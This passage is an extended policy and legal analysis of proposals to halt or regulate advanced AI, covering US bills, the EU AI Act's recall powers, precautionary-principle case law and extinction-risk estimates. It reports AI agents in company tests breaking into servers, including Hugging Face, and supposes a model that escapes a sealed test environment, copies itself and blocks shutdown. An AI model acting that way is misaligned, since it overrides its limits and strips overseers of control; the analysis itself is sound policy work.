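But a short bill still needs a definition. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A narrower bill that borrowed the larger one's phrase about accelerating research would outlaw the coding assistants that engineers at every AI company use. If it covered only fully unattended research, it would be as easy to evade as the ban the nonprofits want. A workable rule probably has to fall between the two, for example by requiring a regulator's permission before AI agents run large training experiments.

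### Testing before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Hawley introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would rely on testing rather than a ban. The Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear weapons research, would run the testing program. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

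The tests would include classified evaluations, third-party assessments and attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks people use to defeat a model's safeguards. The government would report the results to the developer. It would also prepare containment plans and options for the most extreme cases, including nationalization.

To comply, a developer has to take part in the program and give the testers what they need, but its model doesn't have to pass the tests. A company whose model did alarmingly well at designing pathogens could apparently still release it. The government would know about the danger and could warn Congress, but would need some other legal power to stop the release. That makes the bill closer to SB 53 than to a licensing law, although government testers would produce the evidence instead of the company.

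On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published proposals for legislation that would go further. Their ideas included mandatory audits, a regulator with the power to block a release, and limits on the pace of development. The companies usually respond to lawsuits by saying they want rules for the whole industry, and these proposals make that response considerably more specific. Legislation also avoids the antitrust problem with the September statements, because a limit that Congress imposes isn't an agreement between rivals.

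Suppose a company finishes a model that can run AI experiments unattended for a week and finds software flaws better than any human expert. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid the company from even keeping the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the company release it after testing, whatever the results. A regulator with the power to block releases could stop that, but the company might still use the model internally to build a more capable successor. That is why a limit on the pace of development matters. It might, for example, restrict how quickly companies increase the computing power they use for training. Of the companies' ideas, this would be the hardest to enforce, since a company can also move faster by finding better methods.

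Casar doesn't want to rely solely on auditors paid by the companies. At a conference in September, he said that if chief executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, it needs a federal agency like the one for those weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Companies that help design their own regulation may also favor rules that smaller competitors can't afford, as the head of the Federal Trade Commission warned in September. Neither objection is a good reason to reject a regulator that can block a release, provided the government pays the inspectors and exempts small developers.

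### The administration's case against restraint

Trump rejected new regulation in a series of posts on September 14. He argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions would help China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. At the United Nations on September 22, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

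Trump also ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents because, he said, the word "artificial" made it sound fake. He seemed to mean AI in general. If the new name spreads, agency guidelines could use "super intelligence" for software as ordinary as a spam filter, while the Sanders–Casar bill would make developing superintelligence punishable by prison.

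The claim about existing authority is partly true. The government can restrict exports, prosecute computer crime and decide which AI its own agencies buy. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) similarly argues that when an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, the answer is to enforce existing laws. But most of those laws apply after the damage is done, and no federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Reckless companies can therefore stay out of it, though careful ones will probably take part.

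The argument about lost benefits is stronger. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the proposed ban a "profound mistake". ITIF (2026) expects more capable AI to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A pause of several years could delay treatments for people who will die without them, and the bill's sponsors don't estimate that harm in their release. But the bill would leave less powerful systems legal, and some medical research relies on specialized models that need much less computation than a frontier chatbot. The loss therefore depends on how much of the benefit comes from the most capable general models.

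Raus, an opponent of the ban, also argues that an American pause could leave companies using old AI models to find and repair flaws in their own software while foreign attackers use new ones. This is a good reason to let a regulator approve models for defensive use, but a weaker reason to let developers release anything they like, since attackers can use the same models.

### The race with China

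Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Republicans in Congress make the same argument. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky doubted that China would hold back just because America did.

Casar replied that an AI arms race is like racing a car toward a cliff, where the winner falls off first. The disagreement is mainly about whether a country could control the superintelligence it builds. If it could, building one first could bring an enormous advantage, which no American government would want to leave to China. But if a superintelligence would escape anyone's control, it hardly matters which country builds it.

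A lead in AI development makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety. A defender of the race could say it is safer for American developers to reach superintelligence first because they would be more careful than Chinese ones, and that may be true. But a government that treats every month of delay as a gain for China takes on the risks of the race without making the world safer.

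The lead may also be smaller than Trump suggested. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated in early December that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public American models. This is only a rough guide, because companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models. If the gap is three months, a one-year American pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up and perhaps move ahead.

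Casar disputes that they could. He argues that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so a pause on the most advanced American development would also slow China down. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) offers some support. An unnamed US official called training on American models the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. A company that mostly copies can catch up with a rival that has paused, but it needs its own research to get ahead. Chinese developers do a good deal of their own research, so a pause would probably slow them but not stop them.

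The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", but Raus sees little chance that China would comply.

The US-China talks of autumn 2026 give each side some support. President Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit the week the sponsors unveiled their bill. Afterwards the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury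 Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

China no longer refuses to discuss limits, and Trump now accepts that some guardrails could be mutual, which is hard to reconcile with his promise in September not to rein in AI. But neither government has announced a limit on training, a definition of a dangerous model or any inspections. A promise to keep AI under human control is easy to make if each country judges its own compliance. Inspectors could probably find most large data centers, which use huge amounts of electricity. They would find it much harder to determine what the computers inside were doing, or whether a laboratory had found a way to train a powerful model with fewer computers.

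### What Congress can do that a judge cannot

Congress could solve several of the problems that make the nonprofits' lawsuit difficult. It can set a numerical threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, so that a judge doesn't have to decide which systems are "more capable". It doesn't have to prove that every model above the threshold is dangerous, and it can let an agency change the threshold as training methods improve.

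It can also pay for inspectors, and an agency can employ hundreds of them for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors at every commercial reactor and recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. A similar agency for AI could examine a model before anyone was hurt, and no plaintiff would have to show an injury.

A statute also applies to every company in the country, including any that engineers might found to get around an injunction. Companies that sell computing power would have to obey it too, which would make secret training runs harder.

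Congress has less control over dealings with other countries. It can restrict exports, fund inspections and write an agreement's terms into American law, but the president conducts negotiations, and a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The Sanders–Casar bill could direct the State Department to pursue a ban on superintelligence, but it couldn't make an unwilling president reach a deal.

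The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. By early December 2026 it was in committee in both houses, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Casar's narrower bill therefore needs many Republican votes.

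Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, said in November that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, thought even 2027 would be too late. Both timelines run out before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

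## The European Union: a regulator that can restrict or recall a model

The European Union already has the kind of regulator the American bills would create, one with the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Its 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission gained the power to enforce such demands on August 2, 2026. It doesn't need a judge's permission first, and nobody has to show an injury. As of early December 2026, it was not known to have demanded a recall, and its only formal steps against developers had been requests for information.

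### Which models the strictest duties cover

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced with *Article 51*, covers risks that come from the most capable models and can spread widely. The risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' wide reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's SB 53, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. It doesn't mention extinction, but the Act's preamble lists problems with human control among the dangers, along with models that copy themselves or train other models.

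The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold that the Sanders–Casar bill uses for its pause. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold and add smaller models to the category based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. These powers largely address Governor Newsom's objection to the size threshold in SB 1047.

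When a model crosses the threshold, its developer must assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it against theft and test it, including by attacking it. Crossing the threshold does not in itself ban the model. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

More than 45 companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay to the Act, but the Commission refused, as The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported. A year later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the systemic-risk duties, and it strengthened the Commission's AI Office. When the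 office supervises products that run on the developer's own models, such as ChatGPT, it can now inspect the developer's premises in the EU.

### From a question to a recall

The AI Office was hiring 38 more people as enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission has four main powers over the developers of general-purpose models:

1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system.
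2. It can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code.
3. It can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

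The Act calls the third step a "request", but *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring it among the grounds for a fine. For a company with €40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than under SB 53.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of an evaluation. Evaluators can get the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. When it chooses experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. These rules cover much of what Florida's motion left open about who would approve OpenAI's models.

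A recall is the harshest measure the Commission can take, yet it has the fewest written conditions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate", and the text doesn't require the developer to have broken a rule. A court would probably still expect the evidence for a recall to be at least as good as the evidence for a milder measure.

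Under the 2026 implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, but the Commission needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. These measures are the nearest European equivalent of the temporary injunction that Florida wants, though the regulator issues them rather than a court.

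A developer could object that the Commission wrote this power into its own regulation, because the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. The Commission would probably cite *Camera Care v. Commission* (1980). The EU's Court of Justice held there that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the statute didn't mention them, because a final decision might otherwise come too late to be useful.

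All these measures concern the European market. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could obey a recall by cutting off its European customers, and could go on training and selling the model elsewhere. If people have already downloaded the model, nobody can reliably get the copies back.

### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way for developers to decide. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

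A company that signs has to define acceptable risk in advance. For each systemic risk, it normally sets measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that its model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it, then assess the risks again. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the company repeats this until every risk it has identified is acceptable.

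Suppose a developer decides that a model able to break into well-defended networks unaided is acceptable only if monitoring stops 99 percent of attempted attacks. Its next model has that ability, and in tests the monitoring stops only 95 percent. Under the Code, the developer can't release the model until it has closed the gap. The developer doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a judge using Posner's formula would. But the developer sets the threshold itself, and a less careful company might choose 90 percent.

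SB 53 also lets companies set their own limits, but in the EU the Commission can reject a limit as too lax, because the Act itself requires developers to reduce the risk. Following the Code doesn't fully protect a company, because according to the 2026 amendment, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law.

Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They list deception, self-replication and the autonomous improvement of AI systems among its possible sources, so signatories must consider recursive self-improvement before any harm occurs. Signatories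 must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack by their model, within five days of learning that the model was involved.

### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the Commission used its new investigatory powers under the AI Act for the first time. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered training data and copyright, and another covered security, outside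 evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the Act's scientific panel to discuss the incidents. She later confirmed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation, but in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the answers. Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Newsit adds that this could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

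The companies may argue that the Act did not apply to their tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets the whole law as excluding them. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because a company puts a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business, and an agent's break-in to a server does not supply the model to anyone.

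The European Commission has better arguments for applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a passage in the preamble that excludes models with systemic risk from the exception for purely internal use. The Act also requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's *development*, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The Commission also says that internal use can count as putting a model on the market if the model's work is essential to a service that the company sells. A model that wrote most of the code for ChatGPT might qualify.

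But a preamble can't override the articles of a law, and a court might hold that the duty to reduce development risks applies only to models that eventually go on sale. The Commission may have its easiest case with the models in OpenAI's July test that were already on the market. The exclusion for testing covers only the time before release, so it would not obviously protect a company that reduced a released model's safeguards and then lost control of it.

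For anyone worried about extinction, this dispute matters more than the size of the fines. If the companies are right, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it to build a more capable one without ever coming under the Act, as long as it sold neither in Europe.

### How EU judges review a precautionary ban

A developer could challenge a recall in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the part of the preamble that guarantees this review. Suing would not automatically suspend the recall. The developer would have to request a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, whereas in the American cases the people who want to stop the technology have to prove such harm.

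The leading case on the limits of the precautionary principle is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed to speed up growth. In 1998 the EU's governments banned this use because they feared bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, which could make related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this had harmed a patient, and the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk.

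The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait until a danger is fully proved, but may not rely on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first obtain from independent experts as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may reject the experts' conclusion if they give scientific reasons of at least the same quality. The governments had given such reasons, relying partly on an experiment in which resistance spread between bacteria inside live rats.

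Once the evidence shows more than a hypothetical risk, the authorities make a political decision about how much risk society should accept. They can consider how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible. Judges intervene only if the decision is clearly wrong.

The measure must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than necessary. In *BASF Agro v. Commission* (2018), the General Court struck down restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide that can kill bees, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences for the people affected.

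### An extinction claim under the Pfizer test

The Commission would probably lose in court if it justified recalling a model by citing Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go really badly and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction. Neither man derived his figure from tests of that model, and the rule against relying on conjecture applies even when the feared harm is enormous. Germany's constitutional court took a similar view in the collider case.

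Now suppose the Commission's evaluators ran the model 100 times in a sealed environment and it escaped in 30 runs. In five of those, it also copied itself to another computer and blocked attempts to shut it down. A court would probably accept this as scientific evidence of a real risk, even though nobody had been harmed. The tests would serve roughly the same role as the rat study in *Pfizer*, by showing that one important step toward the disaster can happen.

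The Commission would still have no evidence for the later steps, from a copy that resists shutdown to the death of everyone, but it wouldn't need any. It could justify the recall by the damage that such copies might do to hospitals or power grids, and mention extinction only to explain why it would accept so little risk. Under *Pfizer*, unlike in Posner's formula, the size of the loss counts only after the evidence has shown that the risk is real. The test is still easier to meet than the one in *Winter* because the harm doesn't have to be likely, and a well-supported risk of 1 in 1,000 could be enough.

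Proportionality would be harder to show. The developer would suggest milder measures, such as switching off the model's ability to act as an agent or selling it only to vetted customers. It could also argue that a recall is unsuitable because the model would keep running in the United States, and a copy that escaped there could reach a European hospital within seconds. This argument gets stronger the larger the feared disaster, because a European recall does least against a global danger.

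The Commission could reply that a recall would at least keep the model from European customers who might misuse it. That argument is sound but has little to do with escapes. The Commission could also argue that a developer might fix the model for everyone to win back a market of about 450 million people, but that depends on how much the developer needs European revenue. After the fipronil ruling, the Commission would also have to consider how the recall would harm European companies and researchers who rely on the model. A restriction that ended once the model passed the test it had failed would be much easier to defend than a permanent recall.

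## How large a risk would justify a halt

The Commission would have to weigh the costs of a recall against the danger, and judges in most of the American cases would have to do something similar. No law specifies how large a chance of extinction would justify stopping AI development. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate this threshold, and their answers range from about 2 to 97 percent. They disagree mainly about what advanced AI would be worth to the people who survived it.

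### What the surveys measure

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer among the 1,321 who got the most general version of the question was 5 percent. A world in which people survive but no longer control their future would count as disempowerment. The table compares that answer with those of other groups, including superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events in the near future.

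| Who answered | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
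| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Grace and colleagues cite the tournament figures. The panel's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and concern a disaster that most of humanity could survive.

The medians don't show how widely researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Some people who have worked at the leading companies give estimates near the top of that range. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 percent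 within three years. Irving gave no deadline in the statement cited, and Williams assumed there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so averaging their estimates would make no sense.

A researcher who estimates a 5 percent chance of extinction is expressing a degree of confidence about something that can happen only once. An insurer who says that 1 percent of houses of a certain type burn down each decade has counted houses. There is no similar record to check the researcher's estimate against, and nobody would be alive to assess it after an extinction.

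The answers also depend on the wording. Among researchers asked specifically about losing control of AI, 51 percent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment above 10 percent. Among those asked about AI in general, 47 percent did, even though the general risk includes losing control and so can't be less likely. That gap may be chance, since different people answered each version. The public's answers vary far more with the format. When the tournament's organizers asked ordinary people about extinction from any cause, the median was 5 percent in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

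Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median of around 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), presumably because worried people are more likely to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different bias in surveys of AI researchers, who may be unusually optimistic about their field's potential.

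AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey by pointing out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. That is good evidence of what researchers think, but it doesn't guarantee that their estimates are accurate.

A good forecasting record on other subjects doesn't settle who is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI models only a 9.3 percent chance of reaching the score they later achieved on a mathematics test, while domain experts had given them 21.4 percent. This is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' very low figure for extinction, though forecasters can underestimate how fast a technology will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

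A judge would learn little more from asking a chatbot than from reading the surveys. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10 percent, with much less disagreement than among humans. Many of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have published.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such estimates. I think that is right if it means that nobody should put 5 percent into a formula and let the result decide policy. But the surveys support the weaker claim that a large share of the field takes the danger seriously. That claim would carry some weight under the German standard in the collider case.

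### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. A journal published the final version in 2024. Jones stresses that the inputs are guesses and that his aim is to see which of them matter.

He starts from the value of a year of life in the United States, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, running it for another year adds 10 percent of a year's consumption. The expected loss is 1 percent of six times a year's consumption, or 6 percent. The gain is larger, so society should continue. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 12 percent and society should stop at once.

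Even at 1 percent it should stop eventually. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while the life they are risking gets more valuable. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer, after accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction.
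- If every doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years. People would be 57 percent richer, and the total risk would be 4 percent.

The second assumption makes such a difference because it limits how high well-being can go. On a scale where being dead is 0 and an average American's well-being today is 6, no amount of money can raise that person's well-being above 7.

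Jones then considers a single gamble, taken when society adopts the AI. With the ceiling at 7, his formula for the value of the future simplifies to

7 / r − 1 / (r + g)

where g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which future years lose weight. He sets r at 1 percent plus the share of people who die each year. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling from now on. The second term subtracts the shortfall while people are still getting there, which is smaller when growth is fast.

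| | Growth (g) | Deaths per year | r | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 2% | 1% | 2% | 350 − 25 = 325 |
| AI brings fast growth | 10% | 1% | 2% | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 |
| AI brings fast growth and halves deaths | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 466.7 − 8.7 = 458 |

Growth five times as fast makes the future only about 5 percent more valuable. Developing AI is therefore worth the risk only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9 percent (1 − 325/341.7). Even instant, unlimited wealth would raise that cutoff only to 7.1 percent.

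If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Extra years of life, which are also what a person risks losing in the gamble, don't run into the ceiling the way extra consumption does.

The median researcher's estimate of 5 percent is almost exactly at the first cutoff and far below the second. The same survey could therefore count for or against a halt, depending on whether AI would let people live to 200, which nobody has much evidence about.

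Jones himself lists some important omissions from his model. It has no option to wait while researchers make AI safer. It also treats the certain death of 10 percent of people as no better than a 10 percent chance that everyone will die. Many people would consider the second much worse, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the risk the model accepts, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings unlimited wealth without lengthening lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the discount on the future disappears, because an endless future is at stake. But in an example where AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This is largely because the model divides by r, which is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future with AI looks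 about 11 times as valuable. The example also assumes an unchanged birth rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and ignores discounting, doubling lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the fear of superintelligence with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he nevertheless argues that people alive today might be better off getting it fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that remained under control could cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

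His simplest calculation assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it because they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that everyone dies at the launch, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

That figure falls sharply when its assumptions change. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If people discount future years by 3 percent, as Bostrom does in a later version, his formula gives about 44 percent even with the 1,400-year lifespans. An average is also a poor guide to a gamble like this. At a 97 percent risk, death is almost certain, but a small chance of an extremely long life offsets it in the average. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to either double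 their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

He then lets society choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. If the risk is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a catastrophe anyway, so the net loss is also about 2 percent. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at 50 percent risk.

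Bostrom assumes an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, which he gets by spreading deaths evenly over an average remaining life of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Using the actual rate in his formula, with some allowance for aging, increases the best delay in the 20 percent example from eight months to around ten years.

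Counting future generations would lengthen the best delay again. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately and says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, from 2021, looks at humanity's survival instead. In that model, society should keep waiting for as long as another year of research raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If that other danger is 1 in 1,000 a year, the best delay in the same example is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen below 1 percent. At today's rate, around 1.8 billion people would die during those years. Superintelligence might have saved many of them, so somebody who cares only about people now alive could reasonably find that delay too long.

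Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Bostrom's advice is a little more cautious than "accelerationism" suggests. He would move quickly until a superintelligent system is ready, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the real system. This assumes the developer can contain the system during the pause, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and they ran on models much weaker than a superintelligent system.

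### Acting without a reliable probability

Both models need a probability of disaster that nobody has. Legal scholars have suggested ways to manage without one.

Judge Posner, whose injunction formula also requires a probability, proposed in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that governments could work backward, dividing the cost of a precaution by the size of the loss to find the smallest reduction in risk that would justify it. Using his figure of $600 trillion for the loss of humanity, a pause that costs $300 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 2,000. A regulator may be able to judge whether a pause would reduce the risk by at least that much without knowing whether the total risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. The result still depends on the dollar value assigned to the loss of humanity and on whether a pause would lower the risk at all.

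Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, objects to the strong precautionary principle because it forbids every option, including regulation. Banning a drug may kill patients it would have cured, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both the drug and the ban. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed narrower versions. When the worst outcome is a catastrophe and nobody can say how likely it is, a government should pay extra for protection, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected losses. When a loss is irreversible, it should also pay to keep its options open until it knows more.

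Sunstein is more hesitant about maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. It makes sense when the precaution requires little sacrifice, but AI developers and their critics disagree about the worst case of a ban. Somebody who thinks humanity needs advanced AI to survive an engineered plague would see extinction as the worst case with or without a ban, so they couldn't use maximin to choose. The argument for keeping options open seems more useful to me, because a pause can be lifted, but nobody can recall a model that has copied itself around the world.

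In *Probability Thresholds* (2007), Jonathan Masur, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defended the minimum likelihood of harm that courts often require. People are bad at estimating tiny chances, and an enormous potential loss magnifies their mistakes. A minimum prevents such errors, but it sometimes means ignoring a real danger.

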